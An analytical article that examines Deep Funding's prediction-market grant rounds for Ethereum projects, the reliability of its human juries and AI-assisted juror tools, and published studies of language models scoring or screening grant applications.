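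The contest drew 30 entries, and the operators used the winner's weights to divide money through Drips, a service that splits payments between software projects. They don't give the amount. In the same update, they call GG24 the first round in which Deep Funding distributes money, so the sum may have been small or they may not count it.

Predicting individual comparisons was hard. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Alex described a model fitted only to the jurors' answers, which had a mean squared error of 4.22. If the logarithms are natural, a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about eight. Some of that error comes from the jurors, since no model can match answers that contradict each other.

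Traders in the market bet over $10,000 on their predictions. The operators gave ten model builders a subsidy to trade with, and report that five made a profit and three had a minor loss. They present this as good news for a mechanism that rewards accurate judgment.

It is weak evidence of accuracy, though. The market started with about $44,000 in liquidity, and about $38,000 came back. Leaving fees aside, the missing $6,000 went to the traders, so as a group they were bound to come out ahead. The operators call the $6,000 the cost of obtaining information, which assumes that the final prices were closer to the jury's answers than the starting prices were. They didn't report in the update whether this was true, although they had the data to check.

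### GG24: 98 repositories and $350,000

The Ethereum Foundation and Gitcoin then put up $350,000 for a Deep Funding round within GG24. On its page for the round, Gitcoin asks traders to predict each repository's value to Ethereum in the "past, present and future", so the round is only partly retroactive.

An AI model helped decide who could take part:

- The operators carried over 44 repositories from the trial without any checks.
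- They collected 201 more from applicants and from experts' suggestions, and the model that had won the trial contest picked the top 80.
- They removed repositories with no recent activity and those that described themselves as apps, which left 53.
- They added the repository that runs the round itself, by hand, to help make the project self-sustaining.

The total was 98. The model rejected 121 candidates and people rejected 27, so the operators have some basis for calling the process primarily algorithmic. But the model had learned from comparisons among 45 repositories, and the update reports no test of how well it judged new ones. The model also penalised some projects for how they store their code. Grow the Pie, a site that publishes data about Ethereum, splits its code across three repositories, none of which qualified alone. Under Optimism's median rule, splitting a project had usually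 raised its payment.

The same model set the starting prices, which matter a lot if few people trade. One contestant reports that the baseline weights supplied to model builders ranged only from 0.33% to 2.41%, or about $1,150 to $8,400. Another, in the contest's *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* thread, rated the repositories by hand and tried increasingly unequal weights. Each step improved the score, up to a version that gave Solidity 37%. If the market began from the baseline weights, as seems likely, its starting prices were probably too equal.

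Niemerg's *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes how AI also set the starting prices for dependencies. An AI agent searched each project's code to check whether it really used each listed dependency, at a total cost of $10 to $15. A language model then compared random pairs of the remaining dependencies. It argued for each one in turn, then chose the more valuable one and estimated how many times more valuable it was. It considered what would break without the dependency, how hard it would be to replace, and how much work it had saved.

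Niemerg writes that the agent cut 13,099 links to 5,314 and classified about 79% of the original links as unused or indirect. Removing 79% would leave only about 2,750, so one of these figures must be wrong.

By the spring update, the operators had about 500 evaluations from 50 people, including about 240 on dependencies. Traders had made only about $1,500 in trades, so most prices had probably stayed close to where AI had set them. Foundry, a developer toolkit, led with 3.3%, which would be worth $11,550, and go-ethereum had 3.1%, or $10,850.

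Those are the latest shares available, because the operators don't seem to have published a final allocation. They planned to settle the market at the end of GG25, which doesn't seem to have taken place. The contest thread on Gitcoin's forum was still getting new posts on 26 November 2026, more than a year after applicants submitted their repositories.

### Does manipulation only enrich honest traders?

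The operators argue that attempts to cheat make the market stronger. If a project buys its own tokens to raise its share, the price rises above the value the jury will give the project. Honest traders can then sell at the inflated price and profit at the cheat's expense. In quadratic funding, by contrast, a project caught using false donors loses only its reputation.

This would be right if the project could gain only from trading, but it also receives the grant. Moving from 1% to 2% brings the project and its dependencies another $3,500, of which the project keeps $2,800 with 80% originality. Cheating is therefore unprofitable only if the trading loss is larger than the extra grant.

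Suppose the jury will give the project 1%, and its purchases raise the token's price steadily from 1 cent to 2 cents. The project pays an average of 1.5 cents for tokens that will pay back 1 cent, so it loses half a cent on each. What happens next depends on how many tokens it takes to double the price:

| Tokens needed | Cost of tokens | Trading loss | Extra grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
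| 100,000 | $1,500 | $500 | $3,500 | $3,000 gain |
| 700,000 | $10,500 | $3,500 | $3,500 | Break-even |
| 1,000,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $3,500 | $1,500 loss |

The $1,500 in the first row is as much as all traders together had placed by the spring update. Such a small total suggests that few people were there to trade against a cheat, though how far $1,500 would have moved one price also depends on the liquidity.

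Smaller pushes are harder to deter. If nobody trades against the project, its extra grant grows in proportion to the push, while its loss grows with the square of the push. In the break-even case, a project that stops at 1.5% buys 350,000 tokens and loses $875, but gains $1,750 in funding. In this simple model, a small enough push is always profitable, however much liquidity the market has.

The operators' claim therefore depends on other traders selling until the price returns to 1%. If they do, the cheat loses money and gets no extra grant. But correcting an inflated price can be a poor investment. A trader who doesn't already own the project's tokens has to create them by buying full sets at $1 each. To sell 100,000 overpriced tokens, the trader spends $100,000 on sets, receives $1,500 from the sale, and holds the other tokens until the jury decides. The profit is $500, or 0.5%, and in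 GG24 the wait has been very long. The trader could also sell the other 97 kinds of token, but in a thin market this would lower their prices and reduce the profit.

Gasquez warns that a project might also buy its own tokens at the last minute, too late for others to correct the price, because the extra funding could be worth more than the trading loss. Using the average price over the final few weeks would make this more expensive.

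Subsidies for honest traders may help, but they also make reckless bets more attractive. Seer, the platform that runs the market, gives trading credits to builders with good results, which brings in people who can't afford to risk their own money. The builders keep any profit, but if they lose money they return only what is left, so somebody else pays for the losses.

A project can also cheat without any trading loss by changing the jury's answer. *How to Ruin All of Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2025) argues that a prediction market resists manipulation only if nobody can easily bring about the outcome being bet on. In GG24, anyone with an ENS name (a readable name for an Ethereum wallet) can submit evaluations. If a project's friends persuade the jury to say 2%, the project profits on the tokens it bought at 1.5 cents and also gets the extra grant.

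### The operators' defences

The operators and designers have proposed several defences, the first of which is to let the jury overrule the market. Under Yeung and colleagues' design, anyone who thinks a price is wrong can pay for jurors to evaluate that project, and the jurors' valuation can replace the market price. The designers expect the threat of this alone to discourage most cheating. In GG24, the operators can also set aside market prices if they suspect manipulation. Gitcoin's example of manipulation is a model that gives zero to every repository except one. Raising a project's share from 1% to 1.5% would look much less suspicious, and the $1,750 at stake may be too little for anyone to pay for a check.

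Bonds are meant to keep bad projects out. Anyone who nominates a new project would post a deposit, and would lose it if the project failed to rank among the top 128. The operators chose 128 because they expect funding to follow Zipf's law, under which the second project gets half as much as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. With GG24's budget, the first of 128 projects would receive about $64,000 and the last about $500. A bond should discourage hopeless nominations, but it does little to stop a project from inflating its price, and could even encourage this, because a project near the cutoff could buy its own tokens to save the deposit.

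The operators also acknowledge that the amount of liquidity has too much influence on the final weights. Prices hardly move when there is too much liquidity and swing too much when there is too little. They suggest exploring a liquidity-sensitive version of the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a standard pricing formula, in which prices become harder to move as people trade more. This would help a busy market much more than one with $1,500 in trades.

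Liquidity alone would be a very expensive defence. Under the ordinary LMSR, a project that pushes its price from 1% to 2% loses about 0.0031 × b if the jury says 1%, where b is a setting that controls how hard prices are to move. b would have to be about $1.1 million for that loss to reach $3,500. Organisers who start 98 projects at equal prices could then lose as much as b × ln 98, or about $5.1 million, to protect a budget of $350,000. They would probably lose far less, but they would still have to put up the full amount.

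Most builders currently upload a file of weights once. The operators would like them to submit bots that can trade in every round. These bots could monitor all the prices and respond to a suspicious purchase within minutes, but they would still need money to trade with and a jury that gives reliable answers.

For now, the main protection against a captured jury is a three-person committee that decides which evaluations count. The operators call it a stopgap and acknowledge that it holds significant power. Two of its members, Andrew Coathup and Conor Svenson, come from the Dev Tools Guild, whose repositories were among those carried over from the trial. The third, Devansh Mehta, is one of the operators who added the round's own repository to the list.

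## How reliable the human judgments behind the AI are

Deep Funding rewards models and traders for matching the jury, so even a perfect forecast would repeat the jury's mistakes. Those mistakes come from the jurors, the formula that combines their answers, and possibly the AI tool that now helps them answer.

### How one extreme answer moves the weights

When a juror says that project *i* is worth r times as much as project *j*, the target for the difference between their log-weights is log r. Software picks the log-weights *s* that make the total penalty for missing these targets as small as possible:

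Σ ρ(sᵢ − sⱼ − log rᵢⱼ)

It then turns them into shares that add up to 1:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sₖ)

The function ρ sets the penalty for an error of size u. Squared loss uses u². The Huber loss uses

ρ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ δ, and δ(|u| − δ/2) if |u| > δ

Past δ, the penalty grows in a straight line, which limits how hard any one answer can pull on the weights.

Suppose six jurors each compare one pair of projects. Two say that A is worth twice as much as B, two say that B is worth twice as much as C, and one says that A is worth four times as much as C. These five answers are consistent, but the sixth juror says that A is worth 999 times as much as C.

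| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers, either loss | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| All six, Huber loss (δ = 1) | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| All six, squared loss | 81% | 16% | 3% |

With squared loss, one juror cuts C's share by more than three quarters. The Huber loss reduces this effect, but someone has to choose δ. The documentation for one contest entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* suggests a value between 0.5 and 2. In this example, A's share varies from 61% to 72% across that range.

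The Huber loss also needs enough ordinary answers to outweigh an extreme one. If only three jurors had answered, one for each pair, and one of them had given the 999, any share for A between about 82% and 98% would fit equally well. The three answers alone don't show which one is wrong.

In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez analysed 407 comparisons from Deep Funding's 2025 trial and found that 78.5% of the pairs had been judged by only one juror. Removing one juror, who had made 17 comparisons, changed the projects' weights by an average of 34%. Removing the next most influential juror changed them by about 5%. The first juror may have been careless or the only one to notice a real difference.

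### What the jurors agreed on

Allan Niemerg took over collecting jury data for GG24 and began by studying the trial. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, 45 jurors had made about 650 comparisons over roughly nine months. Other counts differ, partly because the operators released the data in batches. Jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project was more valuable, compared with the 50% expected if they had flipped coins.

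Jurors agree much more often when the projects they compare differ widely. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) covers 611 comparisons that 51 jurors made between December 2024 and March 2025. When two jurors saw the same pair of main Ethereum projects, they chose the same one 63% of the time. For dependencies, which range from critical libraries to minor utilities, they agreed 89% of the time. The 63% figure comes from only 60 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 51% to 74%.

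The analysis calls the 89% "striking" and concludes that pairwise methods are ready for wider use. I'm less convinced, because it hardly takes an expert to tell a critical library from a shell-scripting utility, and funders need help with the close calls. The analyst had also volunteered on Deep Funding's jury design and had been enthusiastic about pairwise methods for years.

Deep Funding's designers disagreed about how long jurors should spend on each pair, suggesting anything from five seconds to ten minutes. Jurors took a median of 2.8 minutes for main projects and 1.3 minutes for dependencies. *deepfunding jury analysis* found little sign that longer thinking led to better decisions, and suggests asking jurors to make more decisions and spend less time on each. But it had no correct answers to check the decisions against, and jurors may take longer over harder pairs.

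Jurors seem to be worse at judging how much more one project is worth than at judging which is worth more. The median juror answer was that one project was worth 5 times as much as the other, but the median ratio was 1.8 in the weights that best fit all the answers. Niemerg concludes that jurors overestimate differences by a factor of about three.

Disagreement alone could explain most of that gap, though. Suppose every juror rates one project five times as high as the other, but 28% of them favor the opposite project from the rest. Two jurors would then disagree on which project is better about 40% of the time, as in the trial, and squared loss would produce a ratio of about 2. The jurors would not need to have exaggerated, and the fitted weights may understate real differences.

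Answers from the same juror are better evidence. Gasquez found that some jurors gave inconsistent amounts, for example by rating A at 3 times B and B at 2 times C, but A at only 2 times C instead of the implied 6. No juror ranked projects in a contradictory order, but few compared the pairs that would have made this possible. A juror who compares 12 random pairs from 45 projects, which is about what the typical juror did, has only about a 2% chance of comparing all three pairs within at least one group of three projects.

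The most extreme answer in the trial rated Solidity at 999 times the value of Remix, a tool for writing Ethereum programs. Once Niemerg reconciled it with the other answers, Solidity got roughly 25% of all the funding, which would be $87,500 of GG24's budget. The juror had no way to see this effect in the app. The result may still be right, since the GG24 contestant who raised Solidity's share to 37% kept getting better scores. But a juror who types 999 to mean "much more" probably isn't trying to decide how much of the budget Solidity gets.

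### Asking only which project is better

One remedy is to drop the amounts. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that the round's operators considered this but kept the amounts to avoid nearly equal payments, which would reward teams for splitting their work into several projects. Optimism's voters had produced the same problem.

Software can also calculate amounts from how often each project wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for this, a project that wins 60% of its comparisons with another gets 1.5 times the other's weight. But this measures how much jurors agree, not how much the projects differ in usefulness. If every juror thinks A is slightly more useful than B, A wins every time and the ratio of their weights has no upper limit.

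In his notes on *Deep Funding*, Gasquez suggests fixing the distribution of payments in advance and using jurors only to rank the projects. Jurors then don't have to judge how much each project is worth, which they do badly. However, whoever picks the distribution decides how much the top-ranked project receives.

### Verdict

Niemerg built a new jury app, Verdict, between October and December 2025. Each juror picks the three projects they consider most valuable and gets seven more at random, any of which they can swap for another random one. The juror then compares pairs of projects and can skip any pair they don't feel qualified to judge. For each pair, Verdict shows an AI-written summary of both projects and a suggested winner from an AI model called Nalla-1, with an estimate of how many times more valuable the winner is and an explanation. Jurors also score three projects for originality.

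Jurors praised the summaries more than any other feature. Some who might have skipped an unfamiliar project read its summary and answered. This helps because hardly anyone knows all 98 projects well, but it also means that some answers rest mostly on one AI-written paragraph.

Better software didn't bring in many jurors. Buterin reposted the launch announcement, but after about three months Verdict had around 50 logins, and only about 20 people had completed every step. Most of the data came from people the organisers knew and had messaged personally. Nearly all the data on dependencies came from sessions in which Devansh Mehta, one of the round's operators, sat with a project's maintainers or called them. Niemerg thinks these sessions produced the best data, but they also gave Mehta a lot of influence over who served on the jury.

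Niemerg proposes paying a project only if someone associated with it completes an evaluation. This would bring in people who know the code, but they would be rating projects that compete with their own for the same money. A maintainer who scores their own project's originality would also help decide how much of the money the project keeps.

### Suggestions built from one modeller's weights

Niemerg based Nalla-1's suggestions on a set of weights by Gasquez, who also competes in Deep Funding's contests. Those weights appear to come from Arbitron, a tool Gasquez built in which language models compare projects in pairs. Niemerg used the weights to calculate a winner and a ratio for each pair. A language model then received that answer and wrote the explanation, with an instruction to disagree with the answer less than 10% of the time.

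The summaries depend on the same weights. The prompt for the model that wrote them included each project's place in Gasquez's ranking and four examples of how the wording should change with a project's importance, so even a juror who ignores the suggestion reads a description that reflects the ranking.

The trial's jurors had no idea what a sensible ratio looked like, so Niemerg reasonably offered the suggestion as a "calibration anchor" that they could accept or argue with. Niemerg also invited other modellers to contribute models, but none had by the time of the post.

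Before choosing this method, Niemerg tried having a language model imitate the ten most active jurors. The simulated jurors tended to pick option A when the options were in alphabetical order, and to answer with round numbers such as 5 regardless of what the weights implied. Tying the suggestions to existing weights reduced both tendencies. The median answer in the trial was also 5, so the round numbers may have been partly accurate imitation.

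The trial is somewhat reassuring about the suggestions. Its jurors saw no AI suggestions, yet Gasquez led the public leaderboard for most of the contest using 612 comparisons from nine language models and no jury data. Adding the jurors' comparisons didn't improve the score. Suggestions from a similar source may therefore be close to what many jurors would have said anyway.

The jurors' answers are also used to grade the models, so a model can gain by copying Verdict's suggestions. Suppose a juror would say, without help, that A is worth twice as much as B, but settles on 4 times after Verdict suggests 8. A model that copied the suggestion and a model that perfectly predicted the juror's own opinion are then both wrong by a factor of two. If the juror moves any closer to 8, the copying model scores better. Gasquez's weights are public, so any contestant could copy them.

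The organisers could measure how much the suggestions change people's answers by having Verdict hide them for a random half of the comparisons. They could also check whether the models that score best against assisted jurors still score best against unassisted ones. Niemerg doesn't report such a test.

Such a test would not show whether the suggestions make answers more accurate, because jurors who all copy the same wrong number agree perfectly. To distinguish help from anchoring, Verdict could show some volunteers suggestions with a deliberately altered ratio. If their answers followed the altered ratio, they would not be checking the suggestions much. The sample would also need to be larger than the roughly 200 comparisons of main projects that the operators had by spring 2026. With 100 comparisons in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about 14 percentage points in how often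 jurors chose the suggested winner.

### Pre-filled weights for dependencies

The trial's app also asked maintainers to compare pairs of dependencies, but this largely failed because the lists mixed essential libraries with test tools and code formatters. Verdict instead shows maintainers a table filled in with the AI's weights, and they correct the ones they disagree with, typically four to seven. Several maintainers said the AI had found the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case.

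In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the contestant i-anasop reasoned that most jurors would edit only a few of the pre-filled weights, and so treated those weights as the "strongest prior" for the forecast. Another contestant trained a model on the 162 jury weights the organisers had released. A dependency's rank in the pre-filled table accounted for 60% of the total importance of the model's inputs.

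These results don't prove that the table anchored anyone, because the AI's weights would also predict the jury's well if they were right. The jurors did change the weights a lot. Across the three projects with published jury weights, the pre-filled weights had a total error of 1.037, so the jury moved an average of about 17% of each project's credit. For Prysm, one of the programs that run Ethereum, the jury gave three dependencies exactly 20% each, and it looks like jurors entered those numbers themselves. Anchoring seems more likely for the dozens of small dependencies that nobody has time to review.

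The table can also leave out libraries that matter. Niemerg's conflicting figures for the AI filter imply that either about 2,750 or 5,314 links remained, and the contest's files don't show which is right. The pre-filled weights cover 3,517 links and the contest asked for 3,677, so someone may have removed more links at a later step. The uncertainty matters because maintainers can correct a wrong number much more easily than they can notice a missing library.

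### The committee that chooses the answers

Before the market settles, the three-person committee reads individual comparisons and keeps only those with strong written reasons. Two of the three members can vote to add another. This screening could remove careless answers, such as a 999 with no explanation.

But the members can see which project each argument favours, and they may be more easily convinced by arguments for projects they like. The rule also favours jurors who write well. Someone who accepts Verdict's suggestion can adapt the explanation on the screen, while someone who rejects it has to write one from scratch.

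The committee's choices could matter more than what traders do. One juror's 17 answers changed the trial's weights by an average of 34%, so accepting or rejecting a single juror could shift tens of thousands of dollars in a $350,000 round. The operators list the share of evaluations accepted as a measure to track, and plan to publish evaluations when the round ends. If they include the rejected ones, anyone can recalculate the weights with and without the committee's decisions.

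### Predicting a vote

Gitcoin's contest to predict GG23's results raises the same problem, with donors instead of jurors. Contestants had 36 hours to forecast how the round would divide $1.5 million. Gitcoin reports that Gasquez's winning model had an error of 0.016, that the worst of the 11 entries had an error of 0.034, and that random guessing would usually give about 0.04.

The best models clearly predicted donors' behaviour better than chance. Gitcoin doesn't report how they compare with a forecast that repeats each project's share from the previous round, which would be a harder test. Useful inputs included the number of contributors, how much each had given in past rounds, and a score for how much attention a project was getting.

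Gitcoin suggests that funders could use the winning model to estimate payments for projects that never took part, or to replace the results of a round that fake donors had attacked. It also suggests investigating any project that receives far more than the models predicted. That could catch fraud, but it would also flag an excellent new project. One commenter on the forum said there had been no demand for simulated rounds and asked whether anyone would pay for them.

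Scoring models against donations can also reward them for predicting popularity instead of impact. Suppose two libraries are equally useful, but one is better known and gets 75% of the donations. A model that predicts this split has no error, while one that correctly judges their impact to be equal is off by 25 percentage points on each, so the contest ranks it lower. Using experts as the standard helps only if they judge impact better than donors do, and neither contest tested that.

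Gasquez (2025), in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, asks whether any of these mechanisms beats an expert who spends ten minutes assigning weights by a simple rule, and says nobody really knows. He proposes running several methods, including a simple baseline, and choosing the one that best matches jurors' comparisons. This would show whether a complicated mechanism improves on the simple baseline, but it assumes the jurors are correct. Checking the jurors would require outside evidence, such as how much work it took to replace a library after its maintainers abandoned it.

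## Language models that score grant applications

Deep Funding's models are meant to predict a jury's answers. A simpler method is to have a language model score each application and pay each project according to its score. Mehta, who later helped run Deep Funding, proposed this for Optimism in *LLMs assisting badgeholders* (2023). A project that scored 8 out of 10 would get twice as much as one that scored 4. One forum member objected that a model would probably "evaluate a good pitch as opposed to good impact."

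Most of the tests since then come from ordinary grant programmes, where the model reads a plan rather than finished work. Nearly all of these tests measure how closely models agree with human reviewers.

### One score against a rubric

The simplest design has four steps:

1. The funder writes a prompt that contains its criteria and its scoring scale.
2. Software sends the prompt and an application to the model, which replies with reasons and a score.
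3. The software repeats this several times, often with slightly different wording, and averages the scores.
4. It ranks the applications by their averages.

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tried this on 2,267 applications that two UK research councils received in 2023. They used six small and medium-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google's Gemma 3 27B did best when they averaged ten of its scores. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated:

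| Compared with | Gemma's correlation | Correlation between two people in that role |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the reviewers | 0.26 | |
| One reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average of the panel members | 0.17 | |
| One panel member | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Gemma's correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score isn't comparable to the correlation of 0.24 between individual reviewers, because an average contains less noise than one reviewer's score and is easier to match. The fair comparison is between Gemma's correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers and the reviewers' 0.24 with each other. If each reviewer's score is a shared opinion plus independent noise, a single reviewer has a correlation of √0.24, or about 0.49, with the shared opinion. Gemma's would be 0.19 divided by 0.49, or a little under 0.4. Gemma's score was therefore a somewhat worse measure of the shared opinion than one reviewer's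 score, which was not a very good measure itself.

The gap with panel members is larger but harder to interpret. Panel members had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably made them agree more. Gemma received only two sections of each application and none of the scores or comments.

Thelwall and colleagues estimate that Gemma, given two applications, would pick the reviewers' preferred one between 57% and 61% of the time. This is better than chance, so they suggest that a model could replace the lotteries some funders use, or one reviewer in the first round, but not the final panel.

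The scores would also be a poor basis for setting payments. In one of the four funding calls, the standard deviation was 0.82 for reviewers' average scores and 0.29 for Gemma's, on a six-point scale. If a funder paid in proportion to Gemma's scores, a project one standard deviation above the average would receive only 13% more than a project one standard deviation below it, compared with 46% more under the reviewers' scores. Mehta had noticed the same clustering in 2023, when GPT rated everything between 6 and 8 unless the prompt told it to spread the scores out. Optimism's badgeholders had similarly flattened payments.

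### Planted flaws and repeated runs

A model can agree with reviewers on average and still miss serious problems in an application. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) took six real UK applications and damaged them in 42 ways, such as by inflating the budget or removing a key team member. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, review the damaged versions.

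The model's reviews caught only 21% of the flaws. Reviewing the application section by section caught the most, at 29%, while reviewing it all at once caught 17%. A system in which five AI "personas" wrote reviews and ranked each other's work also caught 17%. Reviews caught 41% of mismatches between the application and the funding call, but only 6% of flaws in clarity. The model seems to have inferred what unexplained abbreviations meant instead of flagging them.

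Scores also changed from run to run. When the model read the whole application at once, only 14% of the variation in its scores reflected real differences between applications rather than noise. Reviewing it section by section raised that share to 50%.

Averaging reduces that kind of noise. If r is the share of variation that reflects real differences in one run, the share for an average of *k* runs is

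kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If scores from single runs correlate at 0.14, averages of ten runs should correlate at about 0.62. This helps explain why Thelwall and colleagues averaged ten scores, and why a funder shouldn't base a payment on a single score. But averaging can't reveal a flaw that the model misses in every run.

Six applications from one university are too few to estimate how often reviews would miss flaws elsewhere. Some of the planted flaws were also unrealistic, such as random abbreviations.

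### Matching scores that were biased

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The models' average correlation with expert scores was 0.22. The highest was 0.33, from Gemma 3 27B reading only titles and summaries. When it read the full text, its correlation fell to 0.24. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were making "pattern-based guesses" and not evaluating the research in any meaningful sense.

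Two expert panels scored 26 of the same applications, and their scores had a correlation of 0.62. With so few applications, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.32 and 0.81. The abstract gives Gemma's 0.33 as 56% of the human correlation, while the conclusion applies the 56% to an average of all the models' scores. The conclusion is probably right, since 0.33 is 53% of 0.62.

This dataset is famous because the human scores were unfair. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same score, and that applicants with personal ties to a reviewer had an advantage. A model that matched the reviewers' scores perfectly would have reproduced both biases.

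Ranking models by their correlation with reviewers' scores can even put a biased model above a fair one. Suppose half the applicants are men, merit has a standard deviation of one point, and reviewers judge merit perfectly but add a point to every man's score. A model that reproduced the reviewers' scores, bias included, would have a correlation of 1 with them, while a model that judged merit perfectly and didn't add the point would have a correlation of only 0.89.

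Sandström and Thelwall removed personal information before the models read the applications, which should have made it harder to favour men or panel members' friends. But they didn't report whether women did better under the models' scores than under the panels'. Researchers could test for gender bias directly by comparing the models' scores for men and women with similar publication records, because Wennerås and Wold had measured each applicant's productivity separately.

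### Tournaments

A tournament never asks for a score. It works like this:

1. Software gives the model two applications and asks which is stronger and why.
2. It repeats this for many pairs.
3. A formula turns the wins and losses into a rating for each application.

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players, is one such formula. Every application starts with the same rating, often 1,500. Before a match between A and B, the system calculates how likely A is to win:

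E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

R(A) and R(B) are the current ratings. After the match, A's rating becomes

R(A) + K × (S(A) − E(A))

where S(A) is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, and K controls how far one match can move a rating. B loses whatever A gains. Suppose A has 1,600 points, B has 1,400, and K is 32. A has a 76% chance of winning and would gain about 8 points. If B wins, B gains about 24, because the result is more surprising.

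Elo gives later matches more influence than earlier ones. This makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but an application doesn't change during a tournament. Playing the same matches in a different order can therefore change the ranking. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fitting all the results at once.

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, used an Elo tournament to help draw up its shortlist. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how separate AI agents first reviewed the literature and analysed each proposal from an academic's and a practitioner's point of view. A final agent read these analyses and judged more than 1,000 matchups between proposals. The process took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual human review.

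The organisation also ran the system on more than 200 applications from four earlier years. It reports that the AI did about as well as its generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that the organisation eventually funded, but it doesn't name the model or give the exact rates.

This comparison favours the human reviewers, since a proposal they left off the shortlist had little chance of being funded. It would penalise an AI for picking an excellent proposal that the reviewers had wrongly rejected. Matching them is therefore a fairly good result. However, the AI may also have had an unfair advantage, because its agents searched for background material and past winners tend to announce their grants online. Stanford Impact Labs doesn't describe any step to prevent the agents from finding those announcements.

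The AI would have changed some of the shortlists, possibly affecting certain fields or methods more than others. Stanford Impact Labs says it can't yet tell whether these differences reflect bias or better judgment, and people still review every proposal.

*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger tournament at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where scientists compete for time on neutron instruments. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared every pair of proposals in each of 20 rounds, and the Bradley–Terry model turned the results into rankings. N proposals make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a round with 50 proposals has 1,225 pairs. Each comparison cost less than half a cent, so that round would cost about $6, while three human reviews of each proposal would cost about $8,200 by the laboratory's estimates.

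The correlation with the human rankings was typically around 0.6 but ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. This is much higher than in the UK study, though the method of ranking probably raised it somewhat. Ding and colleagues broke ties in the human scores with the AI's ratings, and ties in the AI's ratings with the human scores, so every tie became an agreement. They also report that the correlation rises to at least 0.5 in every round after they remove the 10% of proposals on which the rankings differ most, but removing the largest disagreements will always raise the correlation.

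The tournament seems to have compared each pair only once, so the order of the two options may also have skewed the results. Niemerg's simulated jurors for Deep Funding had tended to pick option A. A careful tournament would show every pair in both orders and record a tie if the results differed.

### Pass, fail or refer

A screen lets the model decide only the cases that look clear:

1. The model estimates the probability that an application will get through the first round.
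2. Applications above an upper cutoff pass, and those below a lower cutoff fail.
3. A person decides everything in between.
4. Staff check a sample of the automatic decisions.

The cutoffs should depend on what each mistake costs. If p is the chance that an application deserves to pass, L is the loss from rejecting a good one, and c is the cost of a human check, the model should refer an application to a human whenever p × L is greater than c. If a check costs $4 and losing a good application costs $400, automatic rejection makes sense only when p is below 1%.

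MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social ventures, used this kind of screen in 2025. It received 2,901 applications, and the AI passed 43%, failed 16% and referred 41% to staff. According to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, reviewing them all by hand would have taken over 190 hours, and the tool halved the time.

MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports an audit of 80 automatic decisions, in which staff agreed with 70. In eight of the other ten, the AI had passed an application that staff would have failed, but later reviewers could still reject it. The AI had failed the other two applications, and staff agreed with one of those decisions after a second look.

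MIT Solve reports one wrongful rejection among the 80 decisions but doesn't say how many of the 80 were rejections. If the sample had the same mix of passes and rejections as the full set, about 22 were. One mistake in 22 would mean about 21 wrongful rejections among the 460 or so applications that the AI rejected, but with such a small sample the true number could be close to zero or as high as 100.

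Staff rejected most of the referred applications too, between 59% and 73% depending on the category. MIT Solve sees this as a reason to let the AI reject more of them in future. But 3% of the referred applications, from about 36 ventures, reached the semi-finals, and a stricter cutoff could have removed some of these before anyone read them.

The AI's reasons were less reliable than its decisions. In 53% of the cases where the AI and staff both rejected an application, staff thought at least one of the AI's stated reasons was wrong. They considered its longer written explanation good enough to send to the applicant in 63% of cases. The fifth test of fairness is whether applicants have a way to contest a decision, and an applicant who gets the wrong reason will appeal against the wrong thing. MIT Solve has decided not to send applicants the AI's explanations yet.

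The tool can also influence the people meant to check it. *The Future of Grant-Making*, by Wagh and Hanna, reports an earlier experiment in which a system based on GPT-4 was most reliable at checking basic eligibility. It made inexperienced reviewers more consistent but did little to speed up individual reviews. MIT Solve's later work also found that novices' decisions moved closer to those of experts, but warned that a persuasive explanation from the AI could lead reviewers to dismiss unusual ideas with high potential.

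### Screens that reject too much

A national funding programme in India shows what can happen without the option to refer. Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, asked a language model to sort 959 proposals into "in" and "out". They compared it with a much older technique, lists of keywords that people had written to match the programme's priorities. A committee had sent 323 of the proposals on to expert review:

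| | Language model | Keyword lists |
|---|---|---|
| Selected proposals kept | 148 of 323 (46%) | 255 of 323 (79%) |
| Rejected proposals let through | 96 of 636 (15%) | 115 of 636 (18%) |

The language model would have rejected more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted. This result reflects the design more than language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name the model, and they gave it strict rules for excluding proposals. They also describe no separate set of proposals for testing the keyword lists, so the lists may fit this programme unusually well. But a funder that had used the language model alone would never have learned that it was losing proposals it wanted, because nobody reads the proposals that a screen removes.

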